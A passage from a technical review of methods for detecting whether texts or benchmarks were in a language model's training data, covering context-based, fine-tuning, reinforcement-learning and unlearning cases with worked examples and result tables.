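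On less rigid text, ReCaLL often works as intended. Its average AUC was 0.76 on WildChat conversations, compared with 0.68 for the loss score. On maths questions from Stack Exchange, it averaged 0.63. An auditor who reversed the ReCaLL score because of its results on GSM8K would mislabel most of the conversations, even on the same model.

### Why the ratio reverses the order

The prefix presumably helps the non-members too, so its help alone doesn't explain the inversion. The division in ReCaLL's formula can explain the rest. The numbers below are invented, because Shi, Xiang and colleagues report AUCs but not the underlying log-probabilities.

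Suppose the prefix raises every text's log-probability by 0.3. A member that goes from −1.0 to −0.7 scores 0.70, and a non-member that goes from −1.4 to −1.1 scores 0.79. The member scores lower only because it started with a higher log-probability, so the same increase is a larger share of its loss.

In general, if a text has loss L without the prefix and the prefix lowers that loss by g, then

ReCaLL = (L − g) / L = 1 − g/L.

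If g is the same positive number for every text, the score rises with L. Texts with a high loss, usually the non-members, then rank highest, and ReCaLL's AUC is exactly one minus that of the loss score. If the prefix instead raises every text's loss by the same amount, g is negative and ReCaLL ranks the texts exactly as the loss score does. With g = −0.3, for example, the member would score 1.30 and the non-member 1.21. In both cases the prefix only determines the direction of the ranking, and ReCaLL contains no information that the loss lacks.

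This simple model fits GSM8K fairly well. It predicts AUCs of 0.27, 0.15, 0.02 and 0.02 for the four sizes, against measured values of 0.32, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02. It also explains why the inversion gets worse as the loss score gets better. It fits MATH badly. At 13 billion parameters it predicts 0.10, but the measured AUC is 0.36. MATH solutions vary more, so a prefix may help some of them much more than others.

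ReCaLL can score members below non-members even when the prefix helps members less than it helps non-members. If the member in the example improved by only 0.25, it would score 0.75, still below the non-member's 0.79. It would score above the non-member only if it improved by less than about 0.21.

Subtracting the two log-probabilities instead of dividing them would show how much of the inversion comes from the division. If the prefix helps members and non-members equally, the difference has an AUC of about 0.5. If it helps members more, the difference is inverted too. An auditor without labelled texts can at least check the average ratio. A value below 1 means the prefix usually helps, which is a reason to distrust the published orientation.

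Choosing better prefixes doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) criticises ReCaLL for assuming that an auditor has true non-members and that all of them work equally well as prefixes. It proposes EM-MIA, which repeatedly re-estimates how useful each prefix is. In the tests by Shi, Xiang and colleagues, EM-MIA's average AUC on GSM8K was 0.50. This avoided the inversion but was no better than chance, even though the loss score gave a strong signal on the same data. On GSM8K with worked reasoning, EM-MIA's AUC was 1.00 at 13 billion parameters and 0.50 at 32 billion.

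### CoDeC counts how often context hurts

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use the same kind of comparison to judge a whole dataset. Their detector, CoDeC, needs no known non-members, because it takes the context from the dataset under audit:

1. Measure the average log-probability of an item on its own.
2. Put one or more other items from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
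3. Subtract the first value from the second.
4. Repeat for every item. The score is the share of items for which the difference is negative.

If adding context lowers the log-probability of 85 out of 100 items, the score is 85%. The reasoning is that the model learns something useful from examples of an unseen dataset, but examples from a familiar one add little and may interfere with what it has memorised.

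Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data and report that it separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for zlib and 75.7% for loss. These AUCs are for whole datasets, not single texts. The seen datasets included parts of the Pile, and the unseen ones were benchmarks, news and other material published after the model's training data ended. The two groups therefore differed in date and often in kind, so the result doesn't show that CoDeC could separate seen from unseen items within one dataset.

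CoDeC uses subtraction, so it avoids the problem with ReCaLL's ratio, but a helpful template can still produce a wrong result. In the invented example, the member and the non-member both improve by 0.3, so CoDeC counts neither as contaminated. A templated benchmark that was in the training data could get a low score if further examples still help the model.

### Exposure to the items or familiarity with the kind of text

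There is good evidence that training on a dataset raises its CoDeC score. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on one dataset at a time, the score rose above 90% in every case. But a high score could mean that the model was trained on the dataset's particular items, or only that it predicts this kind of text well.

Two of their experiments suggest that familiarity is the explanation. In one, they fine-tuned a Pythia model on MMLU questions, and it also scored as highly contaminated on MMLU questions it had not seen. Scores rose slightly on other question-and-answer benchmarks but not on unrelated books.

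The other followed OLMo 7B through pretraining. Scores for all the datasets started near 50%, as expected from a model with random weights. Scores for the training datasets rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then stayed largely stable until the final step, 477,000. By step 10,000 the model had done only about 2% of its training, so it had probably not yet read most of the items in the test. Familiarity with the source explains the rise much better than exposure to those items.

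Zawalski and colleagues count training on similar data as contamination, and they state that high scores "do not prove that a dataset was in the training corpus". This broader definition is reasonable for evaluating benchmarks, since training on similar questions can also inflate a test score. But it is too broad for a copyright claim, because a model can predict text in a genre well without having trained on the claimant's book.

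Even as a measure of familiarity, the score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, either because they resemble the training data or because their items are so varied that putting one before another acts like adding random noise. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. They also found that the largest models generally had very low scores, which they take as a sign of generalisation rather than memorisation. Another possible explanation is that larger models use examples better, so context helps them even on text they were trained on.

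### A version that needs only the model's output

ReCaLL and CoDeC both need token probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, replaced the probabilities with a simple check of whether the model's next token is correct. They give the model a document up to some position and ask for the next token, first without context and then after extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset. Context can leave the result unchanged, turn a wrong prediction into a right one, or turn a right one into a wrong one. The score is

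(right to wrong) / (right to wrong + wrong to right).

One patent text in Pythia-410M's training data had 11 changes for the worse and 2 for the better, for a score of 0.85. A patent text from 2025 had 1 change for the worse and 10 for the better, for a score of 0.09.

Only about a tenth of positions change, so testing random positions wastes most of the queries. Lau and colleagues choose at most 16 positions per document where the preceding words also occur in the context, starting with the longest matches. An audit of 100 documents then takes at most 3,200 queries.

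On 11 open models, the method had an average dataset-level AUC of 0.952, close to CoDeC's 0.961 in the same test and far above the loss score's 0.585. For single documents, the AUC was 0.780, and the method detected 17% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. With a threshold set on the other models, it detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. Six of the nine false alarms were for the same collection of 2025 patents. The Pile contains older patents, so these errors look like another case of scores reflecting a model's familiarity with a kind of text.

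The score also depends on how predictable a text is, because context can spoil only right predictions and repair only wrong ones. Suppose that in every text, context spoils 5% of right predictions and repairs 20% of wrong ones. If the model is right 80% of the time without context, the score is 0.04/0.08 = 0.50. If it is right 40% of the time, the score is 0.02/0.14 = 0.14. The more predictable text would then look more like training data, even if the model had seen neither text.

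Lau and colleagues compared their context-based score with plain accuracy, measured without context. With the same number of queries on the same 11 models, their score had a dataset-level AUC of 0.952, and accuracy had 0.791. The order reversed when they fine-tuned models on randomly chosen collections of text, where accuracy reached 0.923 to 0.935 and their score reached 0.858. Because the collections were assigned at random, 0.858 is better evidence of a real training effect than 0.952, though fine-tuning on a few collections also exposes a model to the text much more strongly than pretraining does.

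They also ran a swap test with GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short programming problems. A classifier can tell the two datasets apart perfectly from the text alone. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M for four passes on neither dataset, one of them, or both.

| Fine-tuned on | GSM8K score | MBPP score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K only | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
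| MBPP only | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The AUC in the last two rows is the chance that an item from the dataset used in training scores above one from the other dataset. The score depended on which dataset the model was trained on rather than on the obvious difference between the texts. It also moved in the intended direction on GSM8K, so a rigid template doesn't reverse every detector that uses context. But the experiment had no held-out GSM8K problems. Four training passes may have taught the model the GSM8K format so thoroughly that further examples stopped helping, in which case unseen GSM8K problems would have scored high too.

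### What happened on commercial models

Lau and colleagues then tested five commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A chat model normally answers a text instead of continuing it, so they used prefill, which lets the user write the start of the model's reply. Open models gave the correct next token at 73% of positions with prefill, compared with 74% with no chat format.

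The method failed on the two Claude models. Without context, about 93% of replies commented on the text in an assistant's voice, and the correct next token appeared at only about 1% of positions. When adding context changed whether a prediction was correct, the wrong prediction was a reply of this kind in 90% of cases for Opus and 95% for Sonnet. The score therefore mostly measured whether context made the model start or stop talking like an assistant.

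The resulting errors can raise or lower a score. In all 19 changes for the worse on a collection of biomedical papers, Opus had reformatted the text or replied as an assistant once it had the context. Its score there was 0.95, which would otherwise look like strong evidence of training. Sonnet scored 0.11 on Wikipedia because its replies without context had broken down, though a score that low looks like evidence against training. Opus's score of 1.00 on a set of maths problems came from three changes in a single document. Lau and colleagues declined to treat any of the Claude scores as evidence of contamination.

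The other three models, Kimi-k2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did continue the text, but datasets they had probably trained on scored about the same as material from 2026. GSM8K, which has been public since 2021, scored lower than the new material on two of them. On Kimi-k2.6 it scored 0.16, compared with 0.30 for competition problems and 0.46 for Reddit posts, both from 2026. On DeepSeek-V3 the figures were 0.27, 0.52 and 0.48.

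Lau and colleagues attribute the weak signal on well-known benchmarks to the models' high accuracy, which leaves few predictions for context to change. That would make a score noisy, but it doesn't explain a low score. A low score means that most of the changes corrected wrong predictions, and an accurate model has few of those to correct. The extra GSM8K problems could have had this effect by serving as worked demonstrations. The models may also never have trained on GSM8K, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the companies' training data.

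## What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to the signal

Developers usually train a language model further between pretraining and release, and benchmark items can leak into either stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked answers to prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training favours the ones that earn a high reward. A loss-based detector can work very well after supervised fine-tuning but fail completely after reinforcement learning on the same problems.

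### Why the training objective matters

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same loss as pretraining, usually on the answer alone. If the model assigns probability p to the next token of a training answer, a training step raises that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. This happens for every token in the answer, so the answer's loss falls. Loss, perplexity and Min-K% all measure this effect directly.

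Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a problem and a way to check the final answer. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, for example 32.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
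4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

If 8 of the 32 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 32 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the problem has no direct effect on the model even though it was in the training data.

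These steps don't use the reference solution, the worked solution published with the problem. Training would raise that solution's probability directly only if the model happened to write it word for word, which is practically impossible for a long solution. Its probability may even fall, because training shifts probability from other wordings to the model's own way of writing solutions. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that detectors for this stage need a signal other than likelihood.

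### Finding fine-tuning data in a model's errors

After supervised fine-tuning, an auditor often has something that pretraining audits lack, which is a copy of the model from just before the training in question. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use this base model as the reference for a detector called EZ-MIA:

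1. For each token in the text, take its log-probability under the fine-tuned model and subtract its log-probability under the base model.
2. Keep only the error positions, where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is not the actual token.
3. Add up the increases to get P, and add up the sizes of the decreases to get N.
4. The score is P/N.

Suppose a text has five error positions, with changes of +0.8, +0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. P is 1.6 and N is 0.4, so the score is 4. Doubling every change would leave the score at 4, so a text doesn't score higher just because its probabilities are volatile.

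The method uses only error positions because fine-tuning pushes a token up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The push is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 0.05, but only 0.05 for one with a probability of 0.95. In a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the actual token moved up the model's ranking at 69% of error positions in members and 52% in non-members. At correctly predicted positions, the shares were 32% and 28%. Part of the difference between error positions and correctly predicted ones comes from the measure, since a token that the base model already ranked first can't move up.

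Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on news articles from the XSum dataset to follow the signal during training. On 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.895 after one epoch (one pass through the data) and 0.957 after three. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 54% of members after one epoch and 90% after three.

Even so, fine-tuning made some members less probable. At a 10% false-positive rate, the members that EZ-MIA missed changed in log-probability by an average of −0.15, compared with +0.30 for all members. The missed members also tended to be long. The non-members that EZ-MIA wrongly flagged were short, averaging 94 tokens compared with 363 for all non-members.

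The method of fine-tuning made a larger difference than the size of the model. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small set of added weights, which is cheaper. These are the results for EZ-MIA on XSum after each:

| Model | AUC, full | AUC, LoRA | Members identified at 1% false positives, full | Same, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
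| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.993 | 0.553 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 0.998 | 0.835 | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.999 | 0.840 | 99.0% | 17.6% |

All texts in this comparison were 128 tokens long. That may be why GPT-2-XL has a higher AUC here than in the epoch-by-epoch test, where very short and very long texts caused many of the errors. The LoRA results come from a single configuration, so leakage could be higher or lower with other settings. Still, an auditor who doesn't know how the developer fine-tuned the model can't conclude much from a near-chance result.

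### A learned detector that works on other architectures

Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, replaced the hand-written formula with a trained classifier, LT-MIA. Labelled examples are easy to make because anyone who fine-tunes a model knows which texts they used. The researchers fine-tuned 10 models on 3 text collections each and recorded 154 numbers at every token, many of which compare the fine-tuned model's predictions with the base model's. LT-MIA is a small network that processes these numbers in sequence and predicts whether a text was in the fine-tuning data.

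All 10 models were transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The tests used seven other transformers and three models with different architectures.

| Detector | Transformers | Mamba | RWKV-4 | RecurrentGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.622 | 0.867 | 0.786 | 0.860 |
| EZ-MIA | 0.887 | 0.931 | 0.971 | 0.915 |
| LT-MIA | 0.908 | 0.963 | 0.972 | 0.936 |

LT-MIA did better on the unfamiliar architectures than on transformers, but so did plain loss, which involves no training, so the three non-transformer models probably retained more of their fine-tuning data in these runs.

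This transfer succeeded, whereas the trained detectors on the OLMo 2 benchmark got worse on sources they had not been trained on. Access to the base model probably explains much of the difference. Subtracting its predictions removes much of what makes some kinds of text easier to predict than others, and the features that compare the two models mattered most in all four architectures. Varied training examples also helped. With the total fixed at 18,000 examples, the AUC on unseen combinations of model and dataset was 0.796 when the examples came from one combination and 0.860 when they came from 30.

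Ilić and colleagues conclude that the trace is intrinsic to training on next-token loss, the one thing the four architectures have in common. Their results fit this conclusion, but they did not test any models trained with a different objective.

### Why repeated sampling can miss contamination

EZ-MIA and LT-MIA need token probabilities, but CDD, short for Contamination Detection via output Distribution, needs only generated text. It rests on the idea that a model will keep giving nearly the same answer to a question whose answer it has memorised:

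1. Give the model the question and record its greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at every step.
2. Generate 50 more answers with some randomness.
3. Count the tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each random answer into the greedy one.
4. The score is the share of random answers that need changes amounting to at most 5% of the answer's length.

*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) tested CDD on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Each model trained for three epochs on 300 GSM8K problems plus 100 leaked problems, each included 1, 5 or 10 times. The paper then measured how accurately the detectors distinguished the leaked problems from 100 unseen ones. The table gives this accuracy, not AUC, for the largest model. LoRA's rank sets how many weights it trains.

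| Fine-tuning | Copies | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Full | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Full | 5 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Full | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

After full fine-tuning on a single copy, perplexity separated leaked from unseen problems perfectly, while CDD performed at chance. Sela chose each threshold on the same problems used to measure accuracy, which favours the detectors. With 100 problems on each side, an uninformative score would average about 0.54 under this procedure and reach 0.58 about one time in thirteen, so the weakest perplexity result may be luck. CDD's accuracy was 0.50 despite this advantage, which means that nearly all its scores were the same. Sela found that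 with rank-8 LoRA they clustered at zero for both leaked and unseen problems.

The two detectors can disagree this much because an answer's probability is a product over many tokens. Suppose training raises the probability of every token in a 100-token answer from 0.5 to 0.8. Its perplexity falls from 2 to 1.25, an easily measured change, but the chance of generating the whole answer is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. At 0.99 per token, the chance would be 37%. CDD allows a few differences, but one different word early on often changes the rest of the answer. This would explain why CDD's accuracy jumps abruptly once memorisation is nearly complete.

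A low CDD score is therefore not evidence that a problem was absent from the training data. This failure is specific to how CDD uses generated text, since Lau and colleagues' black-box context score did respond to fine-tuning on GSM8K.

### The same problems under both kinds of training

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning directly. They trained Qwen2-7B on 64 competition problems from MATH-500 (the members) and held back another 64. For reinforcement learning, they mixed the members with 576 other problems and rewarded correct final answers, with a small bonus for the right format. They chose members and held-out problems that the model solved in some but not all of 32 attempts, so that most would produce non-zero advantages. They compared checkpoints trained on each member once or twice under either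 method.

They measured each score before and after training, then calculated

(change in members) − (change in non-members).

This difference-in-differences removes any gap that existed before training and any drift that affects both groups equally. Shihab and colleagues did something similar with a separate clean training run. Here the non-members provide the comparison within the same run, which avoids a second training run but assumes that both groups would otherwise have drifted alike. This is reasonable because the members were selected at random.

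| Model | AUC of loss | AUC of Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| Supervised, one epoch | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Supervised, two epochs | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| Reinforcement learning, members seen once | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| Reinforcement learning, members seen twice | 0.494 | 0.500 |

With 64 problems on each side, a single AUC has a standard error of about 0.05. The estimated change in AUC is much more precise because the same problems are scored before and after training. For loss after two exposures to reinforcement learning, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.009 to +0.016. The upper end is about 4% of the 0.417 increase that supervised fine-tuning produced.

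Reinforcement learning had a considerable effect on the model despite the null result. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 55% to 72%, and 59 of the 64 members produced at least one update with a non-zero advantage. The loss on the members' reference solutions rose by 0.24 after one exposure and by 0.56 after two, and the second figure corresponds to multiplying perplexity by about 1.75. The loss on non-members rose by the same amount, to within 0.01, whereas unlearning deliberately lowers the probability of particular texts. An auditor who compared only the members before and after training would have seen their probability fall and might have concluded that the model had never trained on them.

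The model's answers showed some sign of membership. Before training, it solved members in 14.1% of attempts and non-members in 13.2%. After training, the rates were 17.0% and 8.8%. The 95% interval for the final gap of 8.2 points is 0.8 to 15.9, which only just excludes zero, and more than half of the widening came from worse results on non-members. This suggests that members benefited, but the evidence is too weak to label individual problems as members or non-members.

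Dai and colleagues also looked for a trace of membership inside the model. At each layer, they measured how well a simple classifier and the model's own output layer could each predict the next token of the reference solution. In the deep layers, supervised fine-tuning improved the output layer's predictions by 0.182 more for members than for non-members. For reinforcement learning, the difference was 0.028. The classifier's differences were 0.042 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.002 for reinforcement learning. So the model did not seem to store extra information about the members' reference solutions that was missing from its output.

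They conclude that likelihood-based detectors are most sensitive to training that directly changes the likelihoods they measure. A third kind of training in the study supports this. Some detectors use reinforcement learning themselves, rewarding a model for reconstructing a candidate text and checking whether it reconstructs members more readily. Training with that reward did produce a clear difference in likelihood between members and non-members. Whether reinforcement learning produces this difference therefore depends on whether the reward uses the member's own text.

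The study tested two likelihood scores on one model trained twice on each member, so a detectable signal might still appear in the likelihoods after much longer training.

### Self-Critique and the RL-MIA benchmark

Tao and colleagues look for a different effect of reinforcement learning. Rewarding successful answers tends to narrow the range of answers that a model gives, which researchers call policy collapse. Tao and colleagues expect the narrowing to be strongest on the problems used in training. Their detector, Self-Critique, tests how hard it is to move the model off its first solution:

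1. Give the model the problem and record its greedy answer.
2. Show it the problem again with that answer, and ask for a different line of reasoning.
3. At every token of both answers, calculate the entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens. It is zero if the model is certain and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely.
4. Compare the two sequences of entropies by their cosine similarity, filling up the shorter one with zeros, and multiply by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer.

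If the entropies are (1, 0, 2) for the first answer and (1, 0, 1, 0) for the second, the cosine similarity is 0.95 and the length ratio is 0.75, which gives a score of 0.71. A high score counts as evidence of membership because the model apparently followed the same path in both answers. The detector needs token probabilities, but those of the three most likely tokens at each position are nearly enough.

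To test it, Tao and colleagues built a benchmark called RL-MIA by adding known problems to the data for reinforcement learning. It includes 15 of the 30 problems from each of two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It also includes 50 of 100 problems from each of two sets of logic puzzles, Knights & Knaves and SAT (short for satisfiability). The AUCs on two of the models were:

| Detector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Knights & Knaves | SAT |
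|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* | | | | |
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| ReCaLL | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Self-Critique | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| *DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct* | | | | |
| Perplexity | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Min-K% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
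| ReCaLL | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Self-Critique | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Self-Critique is the only detector in the table that scores above 0.6 in every column. The individual results are imprecise. With 15 problems on each side, the standard error at chance is 0.107, so even 0.72 is only about two standard errors above 0.5. The puzzle results are better evidence because their standard error is 0.058.

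Two of the low AUCs on SAT are clearly below 0.5. The 95% interval is 0.21 to 0.42 for Min-K%++ on the Qwen model and 0.24 to 0.47 for Min-K% on the DeepSeek model. The Min-K% result is not good evidence that reinforcement learning reverses the score, because the score may have been given the wrong sign. Perplexity and Min-K% usually rank texts in much the same order, so their AUCs should be similar when both use the standard orientation, as they were on the OLMo 2 benchmark. In seven of the eight tests in the table, their AUCs instead add up to between 0.99 and 1.01. This suggests that one of the two had the wrong sign, but we can't tell which from the AUCs.

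This doesn't explain the 0.31 for Min-K%++, since perplexity was exactly at chance there. The same detector scored 0.49 on SAT with the DeepSeek model, so the puzzles alone don't account for the low value. Scoring the puzzles with the Qwen model from before reinforcement learning would show whether that training produced the inversion.

Pretraining exposure can make it harder for Self-Critique to detect which problems were used in reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues included half of GSM8K's test problems in the reinforcement learning data for a small Qwen model that had probably been trained on many of them already, and Self-Critique had an AUC of 0.59. The AUC was 0.88 on the tenth of the problems that showed the least sign of pretraining exposure, judged by perplexity, compared with 0.54 on a random tenth. The effect is large but rests on only about 130 problems.

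On OLMO-DETECT, the matched OLMo 2 benchmark, Self-Critique had AUCs of only 0.44 to 0.50, which is evidence against using it as a general detector. The result is weaker evidence about how it performs on reinforcement learning data, because most of the benchmark's sources entered the model through next-token training, which doesn't reward a narrow path to a correct answer.

### Measuring how the model represents a problem

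Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, use the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the input. They first have another model write similar problems with different numbers. They then blank out the same kind of information, such as a length, in the original and the similar problems. LaRA takes three measurements at every layer:

- Representation shift magnitude is how far the problem's representation moves when the information disappears, relative to the shifts for the similar problems.
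- Directional collapse is the cosine similarity between the direction of that movement and the average direction for the similar problems.
- The representation stability index is how much the representation varies across paraphrases of the blanked problem, again relative to the similar problems.

Gwak and colleagues expect a model to react strongly when information is removed from a memorised problem and weakly when the problem is paraphrased. They standardise each measurement against problems known to be clean, reverse the sign of the third measurement, and average the results over the model's layers. LaRA therefore requires the model's weights and a set of problems known to be clean.

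Their main test compared 30 problems from each model's reinforcement-learning data with 30 problems from AIME 2026. LaRA's AUCs were 0.63 on Eurus, 0.80 on LIMR and 0.54 on an OLMo 3.1 model. The two groups of problems are not matched. Before reinforcement learning, Eurus's base model could already solve 8 of the 30 members within five attempts but only 1 of the 30 non-members. Some baselines had AUCs far below 0.5, with Min-K% at 0.26 on LIMR and Min-K%++ at 0.20 on a further-trained Eurus. The Min-K% AUCs are again about 1 minus those for perplexity, which had 0.73 on LIMR, so a sign error is more likely than a real inversion.

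A second test is more informative because it drew members and non-members from the same sets of logic puzzles.

| Model | LaRA | Self-Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| LIMR | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.46 to 0.53 |

The ranges cover two puzzle sets and two stages of training. The results for LIMR are the best evidence that reinforcement learning leaves a trace inside a model even when an output-based detector finds nothing. They are compatible with the null result of Dai and colleagues, who looked for information about the reference solution, whereas LaRA measures how the representation of the question responds to edits.

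However, it is uncertain whether LaRA's published scoring rule uses its measurements in the right direction. The rule counts high directional collapse as evidence of membership, but Gwak and colleagues report that LIMR's members had lower directional collapse than its non-members, by 0.85 to 1.25 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, that gap would give an AUC of about 0.19 to 0.27 under the published rule. The reported AUC for directional collapse alone on LIMR is 0.66 to 0.76, close to what the reversed rule would give. The stability index has the same conflict on this model. Testing each measurement on known members first would show which direction to use when implementing LaRA from its description.

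### An early leak that fades and returns

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) followed contamination from pretraining through later training. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test problems. They then applied either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO to both versions, using only the benchmarks' separate training problems. They measured benchmark accuracy but did not run a membership detector.

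The contaminated models' scores jumped when the leaked problems appeared in training, then fell to about the same level as the clean models' scores by the end of the 25 billion tokens. The gap reopened after the later training. It was more than 2 percentage points in every case except supervised fine-tuning of the smallest Qwen model on GSM8K, and it reached about 4 points at most. Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that continued pretraining had hidden the leaked information without erasing it.

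The gaps are small compared with the noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at 50% accuracy, the 95% interval for a difference between two models is about 3.8 points either way if their errors are independent. The uncertainty from the choice of questions is probably smaller because both versions answered the same ones, and the consistent direction across models also supports a real effect. But the published intervals don't include variation between training runs, which could produce differences of this size. If the starting models' pretraining data already included GSM8K, both versions were contaminated and the measured gap understates the effect of a leak.

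After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Some of the benefit of the leak had apparently become general skill. The part of the advantage specific to GSM8K grew with model size under supervised fine-tuning but shrank with model size under GRPO.

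An evaluator who compared the two versions at the end of pretraining would have found no inflation and might have concluded that the contaminated one was clean. Kocyigit and Yildirim therefore recommend repeating contamination audits after later training, even when that training uses only clean data.

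## Unlearning and preference training, which can make seen text look unseen

Supervised fine-tuning makes members easier to predict, while reinforcement learning with checked answers raised the loss on members and non-members about equally. Unlearning deliberately lowers the probability of texts that someone wants removed, and preference training does the same to answers that people rated as worse. Either can make members less probable than comparable unseen text, which inverts the scores of a detector that treats low loss as evidence of membership.

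### How unlearning overshoots

The sure way to remove a text's influence is to retrain the model without it, which usually costs too much. Unlearning methods try to approximate the result. The texts to remove form the forget set, and the remaining training texts form the retain set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards:

1. Measure the model's loss on some texts from the forget set.
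2. Work out which small change to the weights would lower that loss, as in ordinary training.
3. Make the opposite change, so that the loss rises.
4. Repeat until a stopping rule applies.

Ordinary training makes smaller updates as a token's probability approaches 1, but gradient ascent makes larger ones as the probability falls. Loss also has no upper limit, so nothing in the method stops it from rising past the level of unseen text. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* that the model can end up producing nonsense for all inputs.

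Suppose a model trained on neither members nor non-members would have an average loss of 2.5 on each group, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model under test has memorised the members, and a developer then applies gradient ascent to them.

| Stage | Members' loss | Non-members' loss | AUC of the loss score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| Stopped too early | 2.0 | 2.55 | 0.78 |
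| Stopped at the right moment | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.50 |
| Stopped too late | 4.0 | 2.7 | 0.03 |

The non-members' loss drifts upwards because unlearning a text also changes the perplexity of similar texts, as *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) found. Unlearning can stop too early (under-unlearning) or too late (over-unlearning). In the last row, a low-loss detector classifies nearly all the members as unseen, but reversing its ranking gives an AUC of 0.97, almost as good as before unlearning.

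The reversed ranking identifies the texts on the removal request, which may include text the model never trained on. *Confess What You Know* (2026) studies such requests. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the unseen text too, so an abnormally high loss doesn't prove that a text was in the training data.

### MUSE's privacy-leakage measure

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, measured both failures. They collected BBC news articles published after the release of Llama 2 7B and divided them at random into a forget set, a retain set and a held-out set. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the forget and retain sets, and another, the retrained model, on the retain set alone. After applying an unlearning method to the first copy, they used Min-K% to compare the forget set with the held-out set and calculated

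PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

A PrivLeak value within 5% of zero counts as success. PrivLeak is calculated from an AUC that runs opposite to the usual direction, which this report uses, since it was close to 0 for the model that had memorised the forget set. Positive PrivLeak values therefore mean over-unlearning. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, or 0.53 in the usual direction. A PrivLeak of 108.1% means an AUC of 0.47 × 2.081 = 0.98, or 0.02 in the usual direction. The AUCs below are converted in the same way.

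| Model | PrivLeak | AUC, usual orientation | Score on questions about retained articles |
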